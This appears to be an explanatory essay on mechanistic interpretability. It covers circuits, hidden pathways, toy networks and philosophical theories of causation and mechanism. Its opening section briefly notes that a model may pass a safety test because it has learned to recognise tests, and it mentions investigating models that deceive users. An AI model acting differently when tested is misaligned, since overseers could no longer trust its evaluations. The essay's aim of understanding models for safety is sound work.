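# Identifying which internal components of a neural network are part of its ordinary computation

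## What it means to be part of a network's ordinary computation

A neural network computes its outputs using arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the network's layout and training procedure, and training sets the weights, but nobody writes down the steps by which the finished network turns an input into an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes a broad use of the field's name, for any description of a network's insides, from a narrow use that requires a claim about causes. Under the narrow use, researchers have to show that a part helps produce the network's answer, not just that it is active when the network gives that answer.

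Researchers usually test claims about a network's internal components by setting an internal value from outside and letting the rest of the network compute as usual. This intervention is easy in software, where any internal value can be overwritten. But it may put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, and the network's response may then reveal more about the disturbance than about the network. Researchers want to understand the network's ordinary computation, or natural mechanism, which is the processing that produces its output on a stated set of inputs when nobody intervenes.

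Much of the interest in whether a mechanism is part of a network's ordinary computation comes from AI safety, where people make claims about a model's reasons. A mechanism that runs only when an investigator intervenes cannot have been the model's reason when it acted without that intervention. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, ask whether a language model refuses a request because of an internal concept of toxicity or only because of a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a demographic group. They expect refusals based on the concept of toxicity to generalise much more safely. Outputs alone may not show which of the two caused a refusal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that two models with identical behaviour can run very different computations, and that a model may pass a safety test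 because it has learned to recognise tests. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's investigations of misbehaviour by AI systems often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

### The parts of a transformer

The smallest part of a network is a neuron. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple function, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)). A ReLU neuron therefore has a threshold below which it outputs zero. A part's activation is its value on a particular input, which is a single number for a neuron and a list of numbers (a vector) for anything larger. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer computes on the outputs of earlier layers.

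Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token, and every later part of the network adds its own output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but the layers communicate only through it. Each layer has an attention block followed by a block of neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP. Writing a₁ and m₁ for what the two blocks of layer 1 add, and so on, the stream after three layers is

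h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

where h₀ is the embedding. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

The attention block consists of several parallel attention heads whose outputs are summed. Each head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much weight to give to that position and to each earlier one (how strongly it "attends" to them), reads from the stream at those positions, and adds a transformed copy of what it read to the stream at the current position. The MLP processes each position separately.

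A component is any internal part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, such as a neuron, an attention head, or a whole layer. A direction in activation space, meaning a fixed weighted combination of a vector's entries, also counts. Directions matter because the arithmetic of the residual stream does not single out individual entries. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

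After the last layer, the transformer converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability. To study a choice between two answers, researchers use the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other.

### A worked case and its circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the right completion is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task goes by the name of indirect object identification. Over 100,000 such sentences the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, and the model favoured the right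 name 99.3% of the time. (A difference of 3.56 makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other.)

Their explanation is a circuit, a subset of components and connections proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. It contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others, the S-Inhibition Heads, pass this information on, so that the Name Mover Heads in the last layers attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Wang and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the whole network's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated (replaced by values that carry no information about the current input). The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

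This is strong evidence that the 26 heads can do most of the task. It is less clear that all of them do so in an undisturbed run, and some mostly do not. Wang and colleagues report that eight of the 26, the Backup Name Mover Heads, do not normally move the name to the output and do so only when the regular Name Mover Heads are disabled. A circuit in the published sense may therefore include components that are not part of the ordinary computation. It may also omit some that are, since a network can have two parallel routes to an answer and one of them is enough for high faithfulness.

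### Taking part, as opposed to being able to

A component is part of a network's ordinary computation of a behaviour if the value it takes helps produce the output when the network runs, without intervention, on a stated set of inputs. Several kinds of component fail this condition but are easy to mistake for ones that meet it.

A component can be active without contributing to the network's answer. It may write information into the residual stream that nothing downstream uses to produce the answer. Or its activity may correlate with the answer because both depend on the same feature of the input. For example, a neuron that responds to male names will tend to be active when a model writes "he", even if the model picks the pronoun using other components. Barez and colleagues make this point about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some property off a network's activations.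 A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not whether the network uses it.

A component may also be in reserve, like the Backup Name Mover Heads, but the boundary between reserve and regular components is not sharp in a real network. Four of the eight backup heads closely resembled regular Name Mover Heads even before Wang and colleagues disabled anything.

Some components can change the output only when an intervention forces them to. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call routes through such components hidden pathways. These pathways are inactive on natural inputs, but an intervention can activate them, and the network may then give exactly the answer that the researcher's hypothesis predicted. Nobody knows how common they are in ordinary models. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right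 Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted some in four language models with 124 million to about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which shows that they can exist. In the simplest version, they added ReLU units and set each unit's threshold slightly above the highest value its input reached on any of their benchmark prompts. The units were inactive on all of these prompts and the models' decisions did not change, yet some interventions produced the expected answer through the planted units.

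### A toy network

A network small enough to check by hand makes these distinctions exact. Its input x is 2, 3 or 4. It has three components and one output:

- A = x
- B = ReLU(2 − A)
- D = ReLU(A − 5)
- y = A + B + 10D

On its three ordinary inputs the components take these values:

| x | A | B | D | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At x = 2, for instance, 2 − A is 0 and A − 5 is −3, so neither B nor D exceeds its threshold. The output equals A every time.

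B is a reserve. It is positive only when A is below 2, and then it equals the amount by which A falls short of 2. D is a hidden pathway. It is inactive until A exceeds 5, and the factor of 10 then gives it a large effect on the output. Both have working connections to y, so all three components could affect the output, but only A contributes to it on the inputs 2, 3 and 4.

The network computes B and D on every input too, but their zeros go straight into a sum and add nothing to it. In a real network, a constant output can matter, even if it is zero, because later components may depend on it.

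### Which behaviour, and which inputs

B and D take no part in the computation when x is 2, 3 or 4. But when x = 1, A = 1, B = 1 and y = 2, and when x = 6, D = 1 and y = 16. B and D now take part, even though nobody has intervened on the network or changed its weights. We therefore have to specify which inputs count as ordinary before we can ask whether a component belongs to the ordinary computation.

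The behaviour also has to be specified, because an account of what a type of head does in one task can be wrong about another. Earlier research had identified induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by raising the score of B after A B … A. Wang and colleagues found heads of this type in their circuit, but there the heads' output indicated where "John" had first occurred, and the S-Inhibition Heads used that information.

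In GPT-2 small, a small change to the inputs can also produce behavior that an existing account does not explain. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions the indirect object again, such as a remark that Mary had a good day, between the trip to the store and John's gift. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a mention of John instead left the difference at 3.64, so the extra length did not cause the drop. On the altered sentences, the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that the original sentences could not produce and that the published circuit does not explain.

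How far does this go within what people would call a single task? Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, observe that circuit researchers have no formal definition of a task and in practice define it by a dataset. They wrote several variants of each of four familiar tasks, found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, and tested it on the other variants. Their faithfulness score is

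(m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference and "empty" is the network with everything ablated, so that 1 means the circuit matches the full network and 0 means it does no better than nothing. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that worked in both directions, 86 in one direction only, and 7 in neither. One task was to recall which object is in which box. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

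A dataset can also be too broad. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems and box problems in equal parts, the standard method returned one circuit for the model Llama-3.1-8B, with faithfulness scores of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuits for the separate tasks did badly on each other's problems (−0.17 and 0.12). A circuit that is highly faithful on a mixed dataset can therefore contain two separate computations. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) traces differences between circuits to the wording of the prompts and concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be out of reach, because the possible wordings are endless.

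Differences between circuits are not enough to show that a network uses different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models on one task, copying a token from an earlier sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated extractions on equally common tokens. Connections found for one frequency group also helped on the others, and in every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers that used two separate rules, which makes it less likely that the tests were too insensitive to find one in the five models.

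Rai and colleagues' results fit this better than one might expect. Pairs of circuits that worked in both directions had a median overlap of 0.54 in their connections (1 would mean identical), and pairs that worked in only one direction had 0.55, so overlap hardly distinguishes the two groups. Better evidence for a second mechanism is that one circuit cannot do the other's job, but researchers have to intervene to find that out, by ablating the rest of the network.

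## What theories of causation require of an intervention

Ablating a component disturbs the network, so researchers need a way to tell which disturbances can support a claim about the undisturbed network. Philosophers of science have studied the general form of this problem under interventionism, the view that causal relationships are best understood by asking what would change if someone manipulated parts of the system. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner apply interventionism to research on language models. They compare intervening on a network's components to knocking out a gene or activating chosen neurons with light. They argue that researchers in both fields intervene to find mechanisms that patterns of inputs and outputs do not reveal.

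### Woodward's definition of a cause

Millière and Buckner draw on the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation. Its basic idea, as Woodward (2011) explains in *Mechanisms revisited*, is that a variable X is causally relevant to a variable Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change the value of Y or the probabilities of its values. An intervention here is roughly what an experimenter does in an ideal experiment, where nothing confounds the result.

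The exact conditions come from Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003), and Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, quote them. Suppose a researcher uses some variable I to set X, in order to learn whether X affects Y. Then I has to satisfy four conditions:

- I causes X.
- I acts as a switch for X's other causes, so that they no longer affect X while I is in control.
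- Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
- I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a path that bypasses X.

Philosophers call a manipulation of this kind ideal or surgical. A fat-handed manipulation, by contrast, reaches Y by two or more paths. For example, a pill can help a patient both through its chemistry and through the patient's belief in it, so giving someone a pill is a fat-handed way to test the chemistry.

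Interventionist theories define causes in terms of interventions, which are themselves defined in terms of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes this circularity as one of two standard complaints about such theories. It matters little in work on neural networks, because researchers already know from the program that writing a number into memory sets an activation. They need the theory only for the downstream effects.

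Woodward also distinguishes direct causes from causes that act through intermediaries. X is a direct cause of Y if changing X while holding every other variable in the model fixed changes Y. In the toy network from the previous section, A = x, B = ReLU(2 − A), D = ReLU(A − 5) and y = A + B + 10D. On the input 3, y is 3. If a researcher sets A to 0 and lets everything else respond, B rises to 2 and y falls to 2. This drop of 1 is A's total effect, which includes the response of B. If the researcher also holds B and D at their ordinary value of 0, y falls to 0, and this drop of 3 is A's direct effect.

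### Whether zero ablation is surgical

Setting an activation to zero, or zero ablation, meets all four of Woodward's conditions for an intervention, even though zero may be a value that the component never takes and later components may respond to it in odd ways. The code sets the activation, which then no longer depends on anything earlier in the network. The code changes no other number directly, so any change in the output must come through later computations that use the new value. The researcher chooses zero without regard to the input, so the choice is independent of the output's other causes. Researchers can also run the same network twice on the same input, with and without the intervention, and biologists can hardly ever make everything else start out identical in this way.

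An intervention on an activation can still be surgical when later components respond oddly, because those responses are effects of the activation. Woodward's third condition rules out only paths from the intervention to the outcome that bypass the activation.

An ablation can still be fat-handed if it overwrites more than the hypothesis is about. Suppose that an attention head's output vector carries both a name and the name's position in the text, and that a researcher zeroes the whole vector to learn what the name information does. The network's output may change because the position information is also lost. The intervention is surgical with respect to the vector but fat-handed with respect to the name. Replacing the vector with one from another ordinary sentence would not solve this if both the name and its position differed. Using values that the network ordinarily produces is therefore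 neither necessary nor sufficient for an intervention to be surgical.

The problem with an artificial value, then, is that it can fall outside the range in which a causal relation holds. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, explains this part of Woodward's theory with Hooke's law, on which a spring's extension is proportional to the force on it. The law holds over a certain range, and stretching the spring too far breaks the relation. Causal relations in general have such a range of invariance, within which the effect depends on the cause in one constant way.

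In the toy network, we can work out the range exactly by imposing different values on A:

| Value imposed on A | Resulting y | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 2 | A, plus B, which makes up the shortfall |
| from 2 to 5 | A | A alone |
| more than 5 | 11A − 50 | A, plus ten times D |

The relation y = A is invariant between 2 and 5. On its ordinary inputs the network only produces the values 2, 3 and 4. Setting A to 4.5 is therefore artificial but harmless, since the network responds just as its ordinary behaviour would lead one to expect. Setting A to 0 or 6 is artificial and misleading. What matters is whether the imposed value lies within the range of invariance, and in a real network nobody knows that range in advance. Researchers can record the natural range, though, and staying inside it is the safer course. (How far common interventions take a network outside it is a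 matter of measurement, which a later section covers.)

Knowing every cause in Woodward's sense would not be enough to identify which components are part of the ordinary computation. Setting B to 1 raises y by 1, and setting D to 1 raises y by 10, so both are causes of y. Woodward acknowledges that his definition is relatively uninformative on its own, because it requires only that some intervention changes the effect in some background circumstances. He recommends also asking which changes in X go with which changes in Y, and under what circumstances.

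Some theories of causation avoid hypothetical manipulations and instead look for an unbroken physical process between cause and effect in what actually happened. Woodward's counterexample is a billiard player who puts blue chalk on the tip of the cue. Some of the chalk passes to the cue ball and then to the eight ball, which drops into a pocket. A continuous process connects the chalk to the eight ball, but the chalk made no difference to whether the ball went in. Unused information in a network's residual stream is like this chalk, because it passes through the network without affecting the output.

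### From causes to parts of a mechanism

Philosophers of neuroscience have looked for a more selective criterion for deciding which parts of an organism belong to the mechanism of a particular behaviour. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism if researchers can change the behaviour of the whole by intervening on the part, and change the part by manipulating that behaviour. If they can do neither, the part is irrelevant. Craver used the criterion to exclude mere correlates. In a passage quoted in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025), he notes that blood flow in the brain increases when people perform a mental task, but preventing the increase does not stop them from performing it. He concludes that the changes in blood flow are not part of the mechanism.

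Baumgartner and Gebharter object that nobody can satisfy the second half of the criterion if manipulating the whole has to be an intervention in Woodward's sense. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding consists of events in the plant's cells, including a release of potassium ions and a drop in pressure, so anything that changes the folding also changes some of these events. If, as is usually assumed, a whole does not cause the behaviour of its own parts, the touch must affect the folding and the cells by separate paths, which makes it fat-handed. The same holds for every other way of manipulating a whole, so if mutual manipulability were necessary for being a part, mechanisms would have no parts.

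Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that loosening the definition of an intervention to exempt wholes and their parts does not help much, because the whole and its parts then come out as causes of one another. To prevent this, they also require that a cause can be made to change strictly before its effect, but then a correlation between whole and part could simply be due to the fat-handed manipulation. They suggest instead that if researchers keep looking and never find a cause of the whole that leaves all the proposed parts unchanged, the best explanation is that the parts make up the whole.

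This objection applies to top-down experiments, which intervene on the whole and observe its parts, and not to ablation, which intervenes on a part. But in top-down experiments, scientists do not really intervene on the whole. They provide an input and record what happens inside.

### Matched experiments

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) base their reply on this observation in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. Their main example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which moves backwards when something touches its head. They describe this behaviour as a process that starts with an input (the touch) and ends with an output (the retreat), and they count something as part of the mechanism if it lies causally between the two. When a researcher taps the worm and records from a neuron called ALML, the tap is a coherent intervention on the input.

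Craver and colleagues then set out a new criterion, matched interlevel experiments. It has four conditions, which are jointly sufficient to establish that something is part of the mechanism:

- Inhibition: when researchers provide the input but prevent the part's activity, the output changes or does not occur.
- Stimulation: when researchers activate the part directly, the output occurs.
- Observation in normal running: when researchers provide the input and the output occurs, the part's activity occurs as well.
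- Matching: the activities that researchers prevent or produce in the first two experiments are of the same kind as those they observe in normal running, and their quantitative ranges overlap.

Two examples illustrate the reason for the matching condition. Suppose that touching the worm makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and that an experimenter then drives the same neuron with a steady train of 80 pulses per second and sees the worm turn. The neuron was "activated" both times, but in different ways, so the experiment does not show what the oscillating bursts do. The second example concerns the amount of activity. Brushing the worm's head makes the ALML neuron fire faster. Extreme stimulation of that neuron can poison and kill it, but no amount of brushing with a hair will. Brushing affects the firing rate, and the firing rate can affect whether the neuron survives, but these effects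 involve different ranges of the firing rate, so they do not form a single causal process.

The toy network has the same structure as the second example. The input controls A, and A can activate D, but the inputs 2, 3 and 4 never raise A far enough. Here is how the three components do on the four conditions:

| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | At x = 4, holding A at 2 lowers y from 4 to 2 | Holding B at 0 changes nothing | Holding D at 0 changes nothing |
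| Stimulation | At x = 2, setting A to 4 raises y from 2 to 4 | Setting B to 1 raises y by 1 | Setting D to 1 raises y by 10 |
| Normal running, x from 2 to 4 | A rises from 2 to 4 | B stays at 0 | D stays at 0 |
| Matching | The imposed values 2 and 4 both occur | The value 1 never occurs | The value 1 never occurs |

A meets every condition. B and D meet only the stimulation condition, and with values that ordinary inputs never produce. A researcher who relied on stimulation would accept all three components and rank D as most important.

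Craver and colleagues admit that their matching condition is vague. They have no general account of when ranges overlap or when two activities are of the same kind. In inhibition experiments such as ablation, it is also unclear whether to compare normal running with the activity that the researcher prevents or with the value that the researcher puts in its place. If a researcher sets A to 0 when x is 4, the prevented value (4) is ordinary and the imposed one (0) is not. The wording of the condition suggests the prevented activity. That is a reasonable choice in biology, where removing a neuron does not put it into any natural state, but in networks it permits exactly the interventions that cause problems. The output y is 2 whether A is set to 0 or to 2, but with A at 0 the whole output comes from B, which is inactive on every ordinary input, while with A at 2 it comes from A. For networks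 it makes sense to apply the condition to the imposed values and to check what the other components do in response.

### The two kidneys

The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, and Craver and colleagues describe two kinds of parts that it misses. One is a redundant part, such as a kidney. People normally have two working kidneys, and each can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma by itself. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, and the concentration stays the same unless the system is under strain. The inhibition experiment therefore shows no effect, even though the missing kidney had been helping to regulate the concentration.

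A simple network has this property. Let components A₁ and A₂ both equal x, and let y be the larger of the two. With x = 4, holding either component at 2 leaves y at 4, but holding both at 2 lowers y to 2. With x = 2, setting either component to 4 raises y to 4. So each component meets the conditions of stimulation, observation and matching, and fails only the inhibition condition.

The inhibition experiment alone can't distinguish A₁ from B, because removing either one does nothing, even though A₁ is at work all along and B is in reserve. Removing two components at once doesn't distinguish them either. In the first network, setting only A to 0 leaves y at 2, while setting both A and B to 0 reduces y to 0, but B matters in that case only because A is missing. A working component differs from a reserve in its activity during normal running, so researchers have to look at that activity when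 nothing has been removed. A later section describes several ways real networks make up for a missing component.

The other kind of part the criterion misses is a fixed support. The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the spindle between the pedals. Pedalling is impossible without it, but nobody can drive the bicycle forward by stimulating the bracket, and the bracket does not change when someone pedals. A network may similarly contain a neuron that outputs 5 on every ordinary input and so keeps a later neuron above its threshold. Such a neuron would fail the observation condition if researchers looked only for activity that changes with the input. It still belongs to the ordinary computation, because its value helps to produce the output.

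### What the criterion cannot establish

Craver's book aimed to distinguish good explanations, which name all and only the relevant parts, from bad ones. Baumgartner and Casini argue that a criterion that is only sufficient cannot do this, because a candidate that fails one of the four conditions may or may not be a part. For example, Craver could use mutual manipulability to exclude changes in blood flow, but the new criterion cannot exclude them. Baumgartner and Casini add that the new criterion favours people who want to count more things as parts, since it can never rule a candidate out.

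They also argue that the criterion may accept something that is not a part. Their counterexample has an input, an output and two intermediate variables, Φ and Ω, each of which is either on or off. Ω is on whenever the input is on. Everything else depends on the background:

| Background | Φ is on | The output is on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | when Φ and Ω are both on |
| 2 | only if a researcher turns it on | when Φ is on |
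| 3 | when the input is on | when Ω is on |

Now suppose the experiments take place in different backgrounds. In background 1, with the input on, turning Φ off turns the output off, so inhibition succeeds. In background 2, turning Φ on turns the output on, so stimulation succeeds. In background 3, turning on the input turns on both Φ and the output, so observation succeeds. The values also match, because "on" is the same value each time. But the input does not affect the output through Φ in any background, because the output does not depend on Φ in any background where the input controls Φ.

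This structure could plausibly occur in a language model, with the wording of the prompt acting as the background. A head might respond to the relevant name in one template but influence the answer only in another. Combining results from different templates could then suggest a mechanism that operates in none of them. The obvious precaution is to run all the experiments on the same prompts.

Baumgartner and Casini recommend a test that Woodward and others already use. The researcher keeps the background constant, blocks the other paths by holding their intermediate variables at their original values, and then changes the input. If the output still changes, the input's influence passes through the remaining path. In the counterexample, Ω passes the test and Φ fails it. The test also works for the kidneys. If we hold A₂ at 2 and raise x from 2 to 4, y rises to 4 through A₁.

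The test can also exclude B and D in the first toy network. If y reads a constant 2 in place of A while B and D still read the true value of A, then changing x from 2 to 3 and then to 4 leaves B and D at 0 and y at 2, so nothing reaches the output through B or D. Because 2, 3 and 4 are the only ordinary inputs, the test excludes B and D conclusively for those inputs. Researchers can only sample from a language model's possible inputs, so the test gives them weaker grounds for excluding a component.

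How they block the other paths also matters. If Wang and colleagues had disabled the regular Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small and then changed the names in the sentence, the Backup Name Mover Heads would have passed the test. Holding the regular heads at the values they had before the change, as Baumgartner and Casini's version requires, should be less likely to activate the backup heads. But it combines values from two different sentences, which the network may never do without intervention.

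Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory of parts called No De-Coupling. It defines the parts of a phenomenon as a minimal set such that every cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one member of the set, no matter how many further causes researchers consider. This definition classifies every candidate, counting both kidneys as parts but not the bicycle's bracket. In the toy network, however, it seems to include too many components. Setting B to 1 changes the network's behaviour without changing A, so the set must include B as well as A. The same is true of D. Unless we admit only causes that work through ordinary inputs, the theory includes components that could take part in the computation but don't.

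Şerban (2026) raises a different problem in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*. Craver's original theory was about a relation between wholes and parts. Craver and colleagues avoid the charge of incoherence by redescribing the whole as a sequence from input to output, but Şerban argues that this also reduces being a part to causal mediation, in which one variable affects another through a third. Experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, meet the criterion's formal requirements and establish mediation, and Şerban sees no need to interpret them as showing anything more.

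Craver and colleagues published their criterion before these two papers, but their article contains good material for a reply. They distinguish evidence that something is a part from what makes it a part, namely its position between input and output. A failed inhibition experiment leaves us without one piece of evidence, but it does not show that the component lies elsewhere. A rule that rejected whatever failed the four conditions would reject a working kidney. Researchers can also exclude candidates on other grounds, such as timing or the lack of a physical connection. In a transformer, a head in layer 9 cannot influence what layer 3 computes for the same token.

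They say that their account amounts to a kind of causal mediation, and they welcome its agreement with statistical work on the subject. I see little problem with this for neural networks, because we already know that an attention head is part of the model and want to find out whether the input affects the output through it, which is a question about mediation. The objection that the criterion cannot exclude anything is more serious, because people who study a model's reasons often want to know that some component was not involved.

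### Actual and potential differences

Biologists often call genes the causes of a trait and treat the rest of the cell as background, although the trait could not develop without either. In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) takes up a puzzle that John Stuart Mill raised and asks what justifies this choice, apart from the biologists' interests. Waters answers by distinguishing actual from potential difference makers. *Causal selection in context* (2025) places Waters among the philosophers who look for features that make some causes more valuable in explanations, such as how specific their effects are.

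Northcott describes the central example, a classic experiment on fruit flies with different eye colours. Many things could have changed a fly's eye colour, including the absence of some protein needed later in development, so the protein was a potential difference maker. But in the experimental population only one gene varied in a way that mattered, and its variation fully explained the variation in eye colour, which made it the actual difference maker.

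The distinction fits the toy network well if we treat the set of ordinary inputs as the population. With the inputs 2, 3 and 4, A varies and accounts for all the variation in y. B and D are potential difference makers. If we add the input 6, which activates D, D becomes an actual difference maker.

Northcott objects to this last step. Waters holds that choosing a population only specifies the effect we want to explain, and that the world then determines the cause. Northcott replies that the choice also limits which values of the possible causes we consider. The protein is not selected as the cause because every fly in this population had it, and a different population would have given a different result. So the selection of the gene depends partly on the researchers' choice of population.

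I find this a convincing objection to Waters's claim that he has solved Mill's puzzle, but a weaker objection to using his distinction in interpretability. Northcott agrees that once someone has fixed the population and the effect, which causes are actual difference makers is a fact about the world. Researchers who study a network have to specify a set of inputs anyway.

A constant component, like the neuron that always outputs 5, is not an actual difference maker because it cannot account for any variation in output across ordinary inputs. It can still be part of the ordinary computation. Actual difference making explains why the network gives different outputs to different inputs, which is most but not all of what researchers want to know.

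### Two senses of "normal"

The idea of an ordinary or natural mechanism depends on what counts as normal, and *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) shows how easily the meaning of "normal" changes. In its first example, Assassin poisons a victim's drink while Backup stands by, who would have poisoned it if Assassin had not. The victim would have died either way, but everyone agrees that Assassin caused the death and Backup did not. Some philosophers explain this by comparing the actual events with a more normal version in which Backup is absent and the death does depend on Assassin.

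The toy network matches the story when its input is 2. A and y are both 2, and B is 0. If a researcher sets A to 0, B rises to 2 and y stays at 2. A still produced the output in the undisturbed run, which we can show by holding B at 0, its value in that run. Setting A to 0 then lowers y to 0.

Hitchcock and Knobe distinguish two kinds of norm that make one situation more normal than another. Statistical norms concern how often things happen, while prescriptive norms concern how things ought to be. Prescriptive norms include moral rules, laws and institutional policies, as well as norms of proper functioning for artefacts, organisms and their components. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people combine all of these into a single judgement of how normal something is, and that this judgement affects what people call a cause. In one experiment they describe, a professor and an administrative assistant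 each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, though only assistants are allowed to. Later, the receptionist needs a pen and there are none left. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the assistant.

Only the statistical sense is relevant to research on ordinary computation. The natural distribution consists of the values that occur on a stated set of inputs, whether or not those values are useful. For example, GPT-2 small occasionally gave the wrong name a higher probability in the sentences about Mary and John. The components that produced those errors were part of the ordinary computation on those sentences, even if a user would call the result a malfunction.

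A component can also have a proper function that it never performs. A spare tyre has a function even in a car that never has a puncture, and B might likewise have the function of standing in for A, although it does nothing on ordinary inputs. Establishing this would require knowing something about why training produced B, which interventions on the finished network do not reveal. An ablation that brings B into action shows that B can replace A, but not that B is there for that purpose, and still less that B contributes when A is intact.

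Researchers who investigate a model's misbehaviour may be especially prone to confuse the two senses. If a model deceives a user, a component that represents deception will seem abnormal in the prescriptive sense, and Hitchcock and Knobe's account suggests that people will then readily call it the cause, even if other components were just as necessary for the output. Whether the component affected the output depends on the values it took during that run, not on how abnormal it seems.

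### What this asks of experiments on networks

In interpretability research, ablation corresponds to the inhibition experiment, setting or amplifying an activation corresponds to stimulation, and recording activations on ordinary inputs corresponds to observing normal running. Millière and Buckner ask for a similar combination when researchers claim that a pattern of activations represents some feature of the input. The pattern must carry information about the feature and influence the model's behaviour in a task-relevant way, and the model must be able to get the feature wrong. A successful probe satisfies only the first requirement. Interventions can establish the second, and Millière and Buckner place them within causal abstraction, a framework for aligning a network's computation with a simpler model of it, which is explained in a later section.

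They add that a perturbation away from the training data should not be enough to explain a change in behaviour. This is close to the matching condition, but a language model's training data cover far more than one task, so a value that is common somewhere in them may never occur on the inputs under study. To apply the matching condition to a particular behaviour, researchers first have to record the component's values on the inputs that define that behaviour.

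## What activity on ordinary inputs shows without intervening

Recording a network's activity does not disturb it, so every value and combination of values that researchers observe is one the network reached by itself. However, unused information can look the same in a recording as information the network uses.

The simplest kind of recording shows which inputs activate a component most strongly. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) recorded this for units in AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. One unit responded most strongly to images of beds.

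For an attention head, researchers usually look at where it attends. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) sorts heads into six classes by the position they favour, such as the previous token, the first token of the text, or the token after an earlier copy of the current one (the induction pattern). A head's score for a class is

attention to the target positions ÷ 1/(T − k)

where T is the number of tokens and k the number of target positions. In a text of 101 tokens, a head that gives half its attention to a single target position scores 0.5 × 100 = 50. A head needs at least 30 to belong to a class. Millière and Buckner regard attention patterns as weak evidence about how information flows through a network, partly because researchers can disable many heads with little effect on performance.

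### What a probe can establish

To build a probe, researchers record a network's activations on many inputs, label each input with some property, such as the tense of its main verb, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, considers the separation between the probe and the network a main limitation. The network is fully trained before the probe exists, and the probe's accuracy does not depend on what the network does with the activations.

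A probe's high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the network. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a way to check this by giving words random labels that a probe can learn only by memorising. Belinkov reports that linear probes tend to do much worse on random labels than on real ones, and that the gap tends to be small for more complex probes.

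A probe that passes this check can still find information that the network does not need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help them choose an answer. Others saw the same number of ordinary sentences. For one type of network, a probe for tense was 82.8% accurate after past-tense training and 82.9% accurate after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. Across four types of network and three grammatical properties, the difference never exceeded 2.7 percentage points. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings. With random initial embeddings, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%.

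These were small networks of an older design, but the result illustrates an analogy from Millière and Buckner. If someone threw block letters spelling a word into a pond, an observer with the right equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but this would not show that the pond represents the word.

### Harding's three conditions

Millière and Buckner's three requirements for representation come from Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, which calls them information, use and misrepresentation (the ability to get the property wrong).
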